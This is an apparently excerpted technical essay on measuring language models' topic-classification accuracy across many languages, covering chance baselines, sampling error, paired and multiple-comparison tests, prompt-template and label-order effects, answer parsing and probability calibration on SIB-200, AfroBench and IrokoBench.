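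XLM-R is a useful comparison because a fine-tuned classifier can only output one of the seven labels. It scored 24.5% in Santali, 25.5% in Tamazight, 22.4% in Dzongkha and 25.9% in N'Ko, close to the 25% it would get by always choosing the largest category. XLM-R probably had almost no competence in these languages, yet it scored over 20 points higher than GPT-4.

More than half of GPT-4's answers in N'Ko were probably outside the list of labels, assuming its valid answers had nothing to do with the text. Guessing evenly among the labels would score 14.3% if every answer were valid, so a score of 3.6% means that only about a quarter were. If every valid answer were "geography", the label that is correct least often, a little under half of all answers would have been valid.

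All of this assumes that the 2023 scores are accuracies. If they are macro F1, the lowest score a model can get by always giving the same answer falls to 2.2%, and only Santali, Tamazight, Dzongkha and Kanuri in Arabic script (1.8%) still score below that. GPT-4's 6.6% in Aymara would then be about what it would get by answering "science/technology" every time. The measure therefore affects what the Aymara score suggests about the model, but a score of zero means no correct answers under either measure.

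### Why strong models level off near 88%

Even strong models score well below 100%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 84.8% and 89.2% in 13 of the 15 language families in the 2025 table. It is unlikely to be almost equally good at Japanese, Georgian, Tamil and Finnish. More likely, the last 12% or so, about 24 sentences, depends mostly on how the annotators used the labels.

The seven label names alone do not determine the right answer for every text, and XLM-R's 92.1% in English shows that a model can score higher once it has seen labelled examples. So 88% is a rough ceiling only for zero-shot prompting with this label list. Accuracy also depends heavily on the list. When Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on a version of the English data with 14 labels, its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 92.5% for seven.

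A simple check is whether a model gets the same sentences wrong in English and in Georgian. If it does, the labels are probably causing the errors. People could also classify the sentences after seeing only the seven label names, and their score would show how much room for improvement is left.

The best reference for a model's score in a language is usually its English score with the same template. GPT-4's best score in any language was about 81%, so comparing its scores with 88% would exaggerate its weakness in every language. However, GPT-4 scored higher in 26 languages than in English, mostly by less than four points.

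The ceiling also affects how gaps between regions change over time. The gap between Africa and western, northern and southern Europe is 25 points for Gemma, 18 for GPT-4o and 13 for Gemini. Most of the narrowing comes from real differences in the African scores, which vary by 15 points across the three models. The European scores vary by only three points, and they have little room to rise near the ceiling. If Gemini is better than Gemma at French, this test can hardly show it. A future model could close the gap completely on SIB-200 and still be much better at French than at Yoruba.

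### The error of a 204-sentence test

A test score is also an estimate. If the researchers had happened to pick 204 other sentences of the same kind, the model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n sentences,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 204 sentences, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 204) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives a margin of 5 to 7 points for this test set, depending on the score.

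| Sentences | Used by | Standard error at 80% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Vico and Libovický | 4.6 points | ±9 points |
| 111 | Taxi1500 test set | 3.8 points | ±7 points |
| 204 | SIB-200 test set | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 701 | Al Ali and colleagues | 1.5 points | ±3 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many sentences. SIB-200 has only 1,004 labelled sentences in all, and testing on all of them would bring the standard error down to 1.3 points. Researchers could do this because zero-shot tests need no training data, as long as the model has not already been trained on the published labels.

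Vico and Libovický used bootstrapping to account for their small sample. They repeatedly drew a new set of the same size from the test sentences, allowing repeats, and calculated the score each time. The spread of those scores gives a confidence interval. This method also works for macro F1, where the simple formula does not hold. Their best model's scores in Italian and Piedmontese differ by only about six sentences, but the real gap could still be sizeable.

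The simple formula also works badly near 0% or 100%. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics test of 48 models, instead uses Wilson intervals, which never go beyond those limits. One score of 97.0% has an interval from 91.5% to 99.0%, which extends further below the score than above it. Printing such an interval beside each model's score in each language takes little space and would stop many readers from interpreting differences of two or three points.

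Results for single labels are much less certain. Only 17 of the 204 sentences are about geography, so one sentence changes the recall for that label by 5.9 points. Ovcharov found that Llama 4 Maverick's geography recall in Ukrainian fell from 76.5% to 41.2%, or from 13 correctly labelled sentences to seven, when the prompt included solved examples. Macro F1 gives geography the same weight as science/technology, so some of this uncertainty carries into the overall score.

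Averaging over 205 languages does not remove the sampling error, because every language uses translations of the same 204 sentences. If those sentences happen to be unusually hard, they are hard in most languages, and the average is too low as well. Only more sentences can show how a model would do on other texts, though adding languages does give a better picture of how languages differ.

Some tests are too small for comparing languages. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), a fine-tuned model had a macro F1 of 88.3 on 30 Polish abstracts and 70.9 on seven Estonian ones. The researchers reported the scores but declined to interpret the differences between languages.

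### Comparing two languages on the same sentences

Suppose a model gets 173 of the 204 sentences right in English (84.8%) and 161 right in another language (78.9%). If the two languages had separate sets of sentences, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points, so the 5.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

But the sentences are translations of each other, so a better method is to compare the answers one sentence at a time. Sentences that the model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, say nothing about which language is harder for it. Only two numbers matter:

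b = sentences right in English and wrong in the other language

c = sentences wrong in English and right in the other language

If the languages were equally hard for the model, each of these b + c sentences would be equally likely to count toward b or c, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that such tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

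In the example, b − c has to be 12, but b and c could take many values. If b is 16 and c is 4, the p-value is 0.01, which is good evidence of a real difference. If b is 32 and c is 20, it is 0.13, which is weak evidence. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a table of percentages isn't enough for a paired test. Researchers need to publish the model's answer to each sentence. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* comes with the models' full response logs, so other researchers can run paired tests on them.

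Ovcharov used McNemar's test on SIB-200 to compare zero-shot prompts with prompts that included one solved example per label, for seven models in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech. The largest fall was 15.7 points, or 32 sentences, for Llama 4 Maverick in Russian, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In another reported result, either the change in score or its p-value must be wrong. Ovcharov reports that Maverick's score in Czech fell by 3.8 points, which is about eight sentences, with a p-value below 0.001. If those eight sentences were the only ones where the two prompts gave different results, the p-value would be 0.008, and any further disagreements would raise it. A reader can often do this kind of check with only the published scores and the number of sentences.

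### Two hundred comparisons at once

A significance level of 5% means accepting a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons where there is no real difference. That is tolerable for a single comparison, but false alarms accumulate over many. If a researcher compares two templates in 205 languages and the templates are equally good in all of them, about 205 × 0.05, or ten languages, would still show a "significant" difference. The researcher could easily come up with explanations for these ten results, even though they arose by chance. Comparing every language with every other would take 20,910 tests, and about 1,000 false alarms would be expected if no real differences existed.

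These figures are averages, and one study may have no false alarms while another has 30, because the test uses the same sentences in every language and false alarms therefore tend to occur together. For the same reason, finding a pattern in many languages is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 205 comparisons, the p-value has to be below 0.00024. The Holm-Bonferroni method, which Ovcharov used, is slightly less strict. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, divides the significance level by one less for the next smallest, and continues until a result fails. Of Ovcharov's 28 comparisons, 12 passed, though the Czech result for Maverick should not have.

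With 204 test sentences and a Bonferroni correction for 205 comparisons, a difference can be significant only if it is at least 14 sentences, or about seven points. A real five-point effect in a single language would therefore usually be missed. Gaps like GPT-4's 70 points between English and Aymara are far too large for sampling error to explain, and so is a 13-point gap between regional averages.

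Researchers who only want a list of languages to examine more closely can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. If they set it at 10% and report 30 languages, they should expect about three false alarms. They can then retest those 30 on the sentences they have not used yet.

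## How much the wording and language of the prompt change the score

A gap between two languages that is too large for chance may still come from the prompt. The argument from a low score assumes that the template does not put the language at a disadvantage, yet the SIB-200 tests of 2023 and 2025 each used a single English template for all languages. That template could differ in at least four ways. It could ask for "the category" instead of "the topic", or it could use different punctuation, line breaks or label order. The instruction could be in Yoruba, or it could stay in English with the labels in Yoruba. Studies often change several of these at once, so they can show that the template matters but not which change affected the score.

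### Two templates for the same sentences

The 2023 template of Adelani and colleagues begins "Is this a piece of news regarding", then lists the topics and ends with the test sentence. This can be read as a yes-or-no question, so "yes" is a reasonable reply, as is "no", since many of the sentences are not news, but neither word is a label. The list also separates science from technology, so it names eight topics for seven labels, and the template does not include an instruction to answer briefly.

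The 2025 template of Beyene and colleagues contains the seven categories, the name of the sentence's language, a request for the sentence's topic and an instruction to return only the category.

A strong model can usually guess what kind of answer the 2023 template calls for, but this may be easier when it understands the sentence well. After an English sentence about a football match, "sports" is an obvious reply to a question that mentions sports. If the model understands only a few words of a Nuer sentence, it may be more likely to answer "no" or ask for clarification. The template could then widen the gap between English and Nuer scores even though its wording is the same for both. This is conjecture for these two templates, but other studies that compared several templates on the same model found effects of this kind.

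### Five templates for each task

Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), in *AfroBench*, tested language models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages, and later versions of the paper include models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote five templates for each classification task and three for text-generation tasks such as translation. Their five for SIB-200 are all in English:

- an open question about which category the text belongs to, with no limit on the form of the answer
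- a question whether the text belongs to one of the categories, followed by "category only"
- a description of the model as an assistant that classifies topics, followed by a request to return only the category
- a plain instruction to label the text and give only the category
- a longer instruction that defines each label in a line and tells the model to choose the dominant topic if there are several

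No template was best for all 12 models. The assistant template was best for five, including GPT-4o, and Beyene and colleagues later adopted it with small changes. The template with definitions was best for three, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the plain instruction was best for two. The "category only" question was best for two small Llama models. Read literally, it is also a yes-or-no question, but these models could not answer "yes" because Ojo and colleagues scored open models on classification by comparing the probabilities of the labels. The open question was not best for any model.

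The next table compares each model's score with its best template to its mean score over all five templates. The topic scores combine results from SIB-200 and MasakhaNEWS, a test of classifying news by topic.

| Model | Topics, best template | Topics, mean of five | Difference | Difference for hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 73.3 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.7 | 73.5 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
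| Aya-101 (13B) | 70.3 | 68.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.4 | 59.4 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 47.0 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| LLaMAX 8B | 49.8 | 23.5 | 26.3 | 5.6 |

These differences are approximate. The published mean for GPT-4o's reading comprehension (71.4) is higher than the published best score (69.2), so the two sets of figures can't average exactly the same results. Still, the template seems to matter little for topic classification in the strongest models and a great deal in some weaker ones. It matters much more for hate speech. Topic labels such as "sports" are widely understood, but for hate speech the model has to separate "hate" from "abuse", a distinction that Ojo and colleagues say often confuses native speakers too.

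Ojo and colleagues conclude that smaller models need more searching for a good template, mainly because Gemma 2 9B's scores varied more than Gemma 2 27B's. But the scores of Aya-101, which has 13 billion parameters, varied far less on topic classification than those of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, so size does not explain all of the variation. Aya's developers trained it on instructions in about 100 languages, which may have made its scores more stable.

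Some of the variation comes from a mistake in one of the prompts. The fourth MasakhaNEWS template, as published, omits the label "business" and includes "geography", which is not a label in that test. A model that followed the template perfectly would get every business article wrong. The template gave the best score only for Llama 2 7B, and it lowers the mean across the five templates for reasons unrelated to how models respond to wording.

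### A template that works in English and fails in Amharic

AfroBench's topic averages don't show differences between languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) gives separate scores for every template and language, but on a different classification task. The model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each language has 600 pairs, with the three labels equally common, so a model that gives valid labels without using the text should score about 33.3%.

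One of the five templates shows the two sentences and asks "True, False, or Neither?" Another explains the task and asks for "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Gemini 1.5 Pro scored as follows:

| Language | Short true-or-false template | Template that explains the task |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 88.5% |
| Yoruba | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| Amharic | 34.2% | 75.3% |
| isiXhosa | 29.2% | 69.3% |

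A researcher who used only the short template would have concluded that Gemini could not do this task in Amharic. Testing the template in English would not have revealed the problem, because Gemini's score there was a respectable 76.3%. The order of the languages also depends on the template, with Yoruba 23 points ahead of Amharic on the short one and 13 points behind on the other.

GPT-4 Turbo shows a similar pattern. With a template that uses the labels "true", "false" and "inconclusive", it scored 85.5% in English and 24.7% in Amharic. With a template that explained the task, it scored 62.0% in Amharic. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33.3%, and with 600 pairs, 24.7% is too far below that to be due to chance. The scoring rule probably could not match many of the answers to a label, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from scoring.

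In Lingala, by contrast, GPT-4o scored between 30.5% and 33.5% with all five templates, and even a classifier fine-tuned on data that included Lingala scored 33.3%. Yet GPT-4o answered 61% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly in Lingala, where guessing would give 25%. The Lingala sentence pairs or their labels are probably faulty. A score that stays low with every template can therefore still be misleading if nobody has checked the test items.

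### Whether low-resource languages are more sensitive

On one scale, the IrokoBench scores support the idea that a model depends more on the exact wording in a language it knows less well, but on another they mostly contradict it. The first two columns of figures below give the gap between the best and worst of the five templates, and the last two give that gap as a share of the best score's margin over chance.

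| Model | English, points | African average, points | English, share lost | African average, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 14.7 | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3 | 13.9 | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.7 | 10.6 | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 18.8 | 26% | 66% |

Three of the four models are more sensitive to the prompt in English when the change in score is measured in percentage points, but three are more sensitive in the African languages when it is measured as a share of the model's best score. The results differ because a score can fall less far from a best of 64% than from a best of 89% before it reaches chance.

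A small spread between templates is evidence of robustness only when the scores are well above chance. This is clearest in weak models. Across the five templates, Llama 3.1 70B's score varied by 31.5 points in French, but its African average varied by only 4.9 points. The African spread was small because the model was close to guessing with every template; even its best average was only 38.0%.

Averages also hide large differences between languages. Gemini's scores varied across templates by 41 points in Amharic and 5 in Yoruba. Scarce text alone can't explain this difference, because IrokoBench lists about twice as much web text for Amharic as for Yoruba. A general correction, such as adding ten points to every low-resource language to allow for the template, therefore has no good basis. Evaluators have to try several templates in each language they test.

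### The order of the labels

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models sometimes prefer an option because of its position in the list. The SIB-200 comparisons can't detect this because all five AfroBench templates and the 2023 and 2025 templates list the labels in the same order, from science/technology to geography.

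That order happens to run from the most common label in the test set to the rarest. Two models with equally little knowledge of Nuer could score almost 17 points apart if one always picked the first label (25.0%) and the other always picked the last (8.3%).

Rotating the list solves this. The evaluator moves the labels along by one place in each new version of the prompt, so that over seven versions every label appears once in every position. A model that always picks the first option, or always the last, then averages 14.3%. Running all seven versions takes seven times as many model calls, but giving each sentence one randomly chosen rotation removes the bias on average with no extra calls.

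Piccolo and colleagues tested how well models sort social-media posts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian into joy, sadness, anger and fear. They used several versions of each question and balanced the order of the options across them. The scores of the three best systems varied little, with a standard deviation of about one point across prompts. One was GPT-6 Luna, a general language model, and the other two were "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, was clearly unstable. Order and wording together therefore seem to be a minor problem for current strong models in well-resourced languages. The study did not include low-resource languages, where models are more often unsure and order and wording could affect more answers.

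### English or native-language instructions

Ojo and colleagues kept their instructions in English because models tend to follow English instructions better. That advice goes back to older models. Piccolo and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT often did better with English task descriptions than with descriptions in the language of the text, and another in which an early GPT-3.5 model did much worse with machine-translated templates than with English ones. Bad translation may explain the second result as much as the choice of language does.

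In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), system prompts written in English gave slightly lower accuracy on average than the same prompts in the language of the question, and accuracy varied more between languages. System prompts are general instructions that precede the question. The researchers generated 1,000 of them and tested them on questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They call the loss in accuracy marginal and still see practical advantages in using English.

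Their experiment used exam questions, mathematics and moral judgements rather than topic classification, and the three open models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. More importantly, a system prompt might tell a model to reason step by step or adopt a certain style. It doesn't contain the list of labels or explain the task, so misunderstanding it may lower the score less than misunderstanding a classification prompt would.

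Piccolo and colleagues wrote the task instruction in Italian for all five languages, then ran further tests with instructions in English and in the language of each text. Switching to the language of the text changed the results of the three best systems by less than one point. This is the strongest evidence that the instruction's language hardly matters for recent models, at least among major European languages. It doesn't apply to every small model, since Qwen3.5-2B's scores varied a lot between prompts.

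Slovak is a harder case, though still far better resourced than Nuer. In *The Brittle Compass*, Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026; first published at a workshop in 2025) compared English and Slovak prompts on news about migration. They averaged F1 scores across combinations of several models and prompting methods, including prompts with solved examples.

| Task | English prompts | Slovak prompts | Difference (95% interval) |
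|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly an article concerns migration | 0.499 | 0.478 | −0.021 (−0.058 to 0.015) |
| Whether a sentence concerns migration involving Slovakia | 0.962 | 0.967 | +0.005 (−0.006 to 0.015) |
| Extracting the places people leave and go to | 0.792 | 0.810 | +0.017 (0.003 to 0.033) |

Only the third interval excludes zero, and it is for the extraction task, not classification. Harvan and colleagues write that Slovak prompts often did better than English ones, but their figures for the two classification tasks show no reliable difference in either direction. The intervals describe variation between systems, not between sentences, and the researchers did not correct for testing three tasks.

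Individual models' scores can change a lot even when the average change is close to zero. On the first task, without solved examples, the score of DeepSeek's chat model fell from 0.536 with English instructions to 0.294 with Slovak ones, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. The labels for this task were unreliable, since the annotators' agreement was only 0.326.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the older advantage of English instructions came from models that were much weaker in other languages. In newer studies the average effect is about a point or two, and its direction depends on the task and model. English instructions are therefore a reasonable default for a test in 200 languages, especially since translating them all well would be a large project and would introduce errors. But the least-resourced languages in these three studies are Hindi and Slovak, so the studies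 can't show what happens in languages the model handles poorly, where native-language instructions could easily lower scores.

### The language of the labels

Translating an instruction often means translating the labels as well. If the score then rises, the translated instruction may have made the task clearer, or the model may be better at answering a Yoruba question when the answer is a Yoruba word. The studies above do little to separate these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues varied only the general instructions and the others report the effect of the instruction language as a whole.

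A simple design would use four templates per language: English instruction with English labels, English instruction with native labels, native instruction with English labels, and native instruction with native labels. If native labels raise the score equally under both instructions, the gain comes from the label language. The evaluator only has to translate seven labels and one or two sentences, but the scoring rule has to accept the translated labels.

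A translated label may cover a different range of meanings from the original. In French, "travel" could become *voyage* or *tourisme*. A sentence about a bus timetable fits *voyage* better, but its correct label under the English scheme is the same either way. Label names can matter even within English. Both IrokoBench templates with the striking failures in Amharic used "true" and "false" instead of "entailment" and "contradiction", although their wording also differed in other ways.

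### Why choosing the best template inflates the score

A researcher who doesn't know which of five templates is best may run all of them and report the highest score. This isn't possible in real zero-shot use. A newsroom with no labelled Nuer articles, for example, cannot know which template works best in Nuer. If it labels 100 articles to find out, it could also put some of them into the prompt as solved examples, and the method would no longer be zero-shot. Piccolo and colleagues cite earlier work with the same objection to choosing prompts on labelled data.

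Reporting the highest score also exaggerates it, even when the templates are equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with each of five templates. On 204 sentences, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the five scores will scatter around 80%. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of five lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

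expected excess = 1.16 × 2.8 = 3.3 points

The researcher would report about 83.3% for a model whose accuracy is 80%. The excess would be 2.4 points with three templates and 4.3 points with ten.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all five templates use the same sentences. If the sample happens to contain many hard sentences, all five scores fall together, and that shared part of the error has no influence on which template wins. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two templates, then

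expected excess = 1.16 × 2.8 × √(1 − r)

The excess is 2.3 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 1.6 points with a correlation of 0.75. It also shrinks when one template is clearly better than the rest, because chance then has little effect on which one is chosen.

Choosing a separate template for each language is riskier than choosing one for all of them, because it inflates the score in every language, and by more where the score is lower. If errors are independent, the excess is 4.1 points at 50% accuracy, where the standard error is 3.5 points, and 2.6 points at 88%. The gap between a strong and a weak language would thus look about 1.4 points smaller than it is. AfroBench chose one template per model and dataset across all languages, which should keep the effect smaller.

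Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the template on some sentences and reporting the score on others. A zero-shot test doesn't use SIB-200's training and development sentences, so they are available for choosing the template. Choosing on labelled English sentences only would be closer to real zero-shot use. In the IrokoBench data, this would have worked well for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the template that explains the task was best for all four in English and on average across the African languages. It would have failed for Gemma 2 9B, whose best template in English was not its best in African languages.

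### Best, mean, spread or one fixed template

Ojo and colleagues report each model's score on its best template so that no model suffers from a wording that doesn't suit it. This is appropriate for measuring capability. If even the best of five varied templates gives a low score, a bad template is a much less plausible explanation. The drawback is the selection effect, which gives a team that tries 20 templates an unfair advantage over one that tries three.

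The mean is closer to the score a user can expect from an untested template. It avoids the selection effect, but it depends on which templates the researchers included. The faulty MasakhaNEWS template lowers the mean, and adding four good templates would raise it, without any change to the model.

Neither figure is very useful without the spread across templates. A 5-point gap between two models means little if each model's score changes by 15 points when the template changes. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the difference between the best and worst scores, which tends to grow as templates are added. Authors also have to say which measure they used. AfroBench prints a plus-or-minus figure beside each mean, but its caption mentions both standard deviations and confidence intervals. Judging by the separate template scores in IrokoBench, the figure is roughly two standard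 deviations.

A single fixed template costs less to run than several. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Beyene and colleagues had more than 200 languages to cover, so they ran one template once. A fixed template also makes results comparable from year to year, and it suits a company that will use exactly that wording. But it is the weakest basis for saying that a model lacks a capability in a particular language, as Gemini's 34.2% in Amharic shows.

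For that kind of claim, it is most useful to publish the score for every template in every language, as IrokoBench does. Readers can then calculate the best score, the mean and the spread, and check whether a gap holds across templates. GPT-4o scores 25 points higher in English than its average across the African languages with the template that explains the task, and 13 points higher with one that casts the model as a language expert. Leaving out the doubtful Lingala data would narrow the gap by one or two points. The gap remains with all five templates, so the choice of template does not explain it, but its size is uncertain by more than ten points.

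## How the model's answer is turned into a label

On IrokoBench's sentence-pair task, which has three labels, GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.7% in Amharic with one template, below the roughly 33.3% expected from guessing. The scoring rule probably could not match many of its answers to a label. Treating a low score as evidence of poor ability assumes that this does not happen. A rule that matches the text of a reply can leave an answer without a label. Comparing the probabilities of the labels avoids this problem, but the label chosen may be one that the model rates as most probable regardless of the input.

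### Matching the text of the reply

An exact-match rule accepts the reply "Sports." but rejects "The topic is sports". A looser rule, which searches the reply for any of the labels, accepts both. But "This is about sports, not politics" contains two labels, so the program must take the first, take the last or reject the answer.

A sensible reply can also fit none of the labels. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (2026) reports that models prompted to classify clinical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi tended to reply with a plausible diagnosis in their own words or with a mixture of categories. Forcing these replies into the fixed categories added further errors.

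The model may reply in the language of the sentence it is classifying, such as "espò" for sports in Haitian Creole. A scoring program can accept such replies if it has a list of translated labels. For seven labels in 205 languages, the list would need 1,435 entries plus synonyms, which is much less work than translating the sentences.

The EuroLLM results show that a program can also accept answers it should reject. Vico and Libovický told the model not to add explanations, but in French it often listed all the labels anyway. The published figures suggest that the program still gave every French answer a label. Pooled precision counts only the answers that received a label, while pooled recall counts every sentence, so the two differ only if some answers are invalid. In Piedmontese, EuroLLM's precision was 0.583 and its recall 0.575, which fits 42 correct answers out of 72 valid ones and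 73 sentences. In French, both were 0.479, which fits 35 correct answers out of 73 valid ones.

The program apparently gave every French reply a label, including replies that were lists of labels. If it took the first label in each list, it would often have recorded "science" or "science/technology" for a sentence about something else. A model can therefore have no recorded invalid answers even if it failed to answer properly.

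### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can score each label without reading a reply. Let x be the whole prompt, including the test sentence, and let label i consist of the tokens t1 to tm. The usual score, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) defines it for multiple-choice questions, is

score(i) = log P(t1 | x) + log P(t2 | x, t1) + … + log P(tm | x, t1, …, tm−1)

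One way to choose a label is to score each candidate by the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that label next, then take the label with the highest score as the answer. Companies often do not release these probabilities for their commercial models, so a table that compares open and commercial models may use different scoring rules for the two groups.

Every extra token lowers the sum, so raw scores tend to favour short labels. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two corrections for length:

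score per token = score(i) / number of tokens in label i

score per byte = score(i) / number of bytes in label i

Suppose "sports" is a single token with a probability of 0.18, while "science/technology" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The later tokens are very likely because the prompt has just listed the full label. The probability of the whole label is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, so "sports" has the higher raw score. The average log probability per token is −1.71 for "sports" and −0.61 for "science/technology", so scoring by this average changes the answer to "science/technology". Dividing the log probability by the label's length in bytes, where each English letter takes one byte, also changes the answer.

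*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, reports only minor differences between normalising by tokens and by characters when the answers are long or similar in length. Topic labels are short and differ in length, so the choice of normalisation probably matters more for them.

Synonyms cause a separate problem because they compete with each other for probability, as "computer" and "PC" do (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021, *Surface Form Competition*). A model that recognises a football match may give much of its probability to "football" and "soccer", which leaves less for "sports". "Politics" could then be the highest-scoring label even though the model identified the topic correctly. Listing the labels in the prompt should reduce this effect, because the prompt then specifies which words to use.

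### Label bias and how to correct it

A model can also give one label a higher probability than another before it is given any text to classify. *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2023) gives an example with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT classified product reviews by filling in "good" or "bad". With no review, it gave "good" a probability of 0.92 and "bad" 0.08. Accepting "good" only when its probability exceeded about 0.95, instead of 0.5, improved the results by more than 25%.

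One remedy is to run the same prompt with a content-free text, such as "N/A" or nothing, in place of the sentence. This gives an estimate of the bias, which the researcher then removes. Holtzman and colleagues base their correction on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the sentence raises the probability of a label:

PMI(i) = log P(label i | sentence) − log P(label i | content-free text)

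*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) proposes contextual calibration, which in its basic form divides one probability by the other:

calibrated(i) = P(label i | sentence) / P(label i | content-free text)

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the two formulas give the same label if they use the same content-free text.

The invented example below uses the Haitian Creole sentence about the team that scored two goals. The table shows three of the labels.

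| Label | Probability with the sentence | Probability with "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| politics | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| sports | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| travel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Without calibration, the predicted label is "politics", which is wrong. The model already gave "politics" a higher probability than "sports" when there was no text to classify. Adding the sentence lowered the probability of "politics" and tripled that of "sports", so calibration gives the correct label, "sports".

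Now suppose that the English version raises "sports" to 0.70. The model then labels the English sentence correctly without calibration. Its bias is the same in both languages, but it causes more errors in Creole, where the model gets less information from the sentence. Calibration would therefore remove some of the gap between the two languages, even though the model is better at English.

Calibration has produced large gains in older models. In *Calibrate Before Use*, it raised GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy on AG News, a set of English news articles sorted into four topics, from 43.9% to 73.9%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark on Extremely Weakly Supervised Text Classification*, tested GPT-2 on 11 English datasets and found that calibrating the label probabilities raised scores by about 20 points.

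Nie and colleagues machine-translated AG News into 25 languages. Their best calibration method raised the average accuracy of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, from 32.8% to 53.8%, and that of XLM-R base from 45.4% to 63.3%. The method estimates a model's bias toward each label from that label's average probability over all test texts, so it needs the texts but not their correct labels. Gains for mBERT were generally larger in low-resource languages included in its training data than in languages absent from that data. They also tended to be larger in Indo-European and Dravidian languages than in Austronesian and Niger-Congo ones. Calibration cannot add knowledge to a model, and it may even widen the gap between languages.

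Contextual calibration can also make scores worse. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on three sets of English tweets, and calibration lowered its average zero-shot macro F1 from 56.0 to 30.9. One reason is that "N/A" is not neutral, and in sentiment tasks, calibrating with it biased GPT-J towards the positive label. The subject matter of a dataset also biases the model. Given random words from a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, although it had no such preference when given random English words.

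Fei and colleagues therefore used random words from the test texts as the content-free text and averaged over 20 samples, which raised the score to 65.9. The invented example shows how much the label can depend on a single estimate. If the model had given "travel" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.20 for "N/A", the ratio for "travel" would be 5, and calibration would choose that label.

### Why translated labels are hard to compare

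A researcher who scores Yoruba sentences by label probabilities compares the Yoruba labels only with each other. But the number of tokens in each label varies by language, so the scoring can favour different answers in different languages. In one language, the word for "health" may be one token and the word for "sports" five. Raw scores would then favour "health", the shorter label, in that language and perhaps "sports" in English, even though the test sentences are translations of each other.

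Dividing a label's score by its number of tokens makes the result depend on how the tokeniser splits each word. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models can assign the same probability to every string and still get different scores per token. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this, but labels still differ in length, and some have more synonyms than others. Any correction for label bias also has to be worked out separately for each language.

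Using different languages for the prompt and the label words can also lower accuracy. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on SIB-200 in *Enhancing Small Language Models for Cross-Lingual Generalized Zero-Shot Classification*. They had the large version of XLM-R complete the words "In this sentence, the topic is about" and compared the probabilities of words related to the English labels. When they machine-translated the prompt but still used those English words, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 31.9% in French and from 67.2% to 20.6% in Esperanto. This is probably because the model gives French words higher probability after a French prompt, though poor translation may also have contributed.

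Keeping both the instruction and the labels in English avoids most of these problems. Evaluators can also list the labels as A to G and compare the probabilities of the letters, which usually take one token each. The model then has to connect each letter with its label, and it may be biased toward some letters, so evaluators still have to rotate the list.

### Llama 3.1 in Amharic

Philippy and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 15 times as many parameters as their version of XLM-R. They prompted Llama for a written answer instead of comparing label probabilities.

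| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, written answer | XLM-R, label-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.0% | 61.8% |
| Georgian | 5.4% | 66.2% |
| Khmer | 3.4% | 66.7% |
| Burmese | 2.5% | 61.8% |
| Amharic | 2.5% | 59.8% |
| Average of four Dravidian languages | 8.6% | 64.8% |

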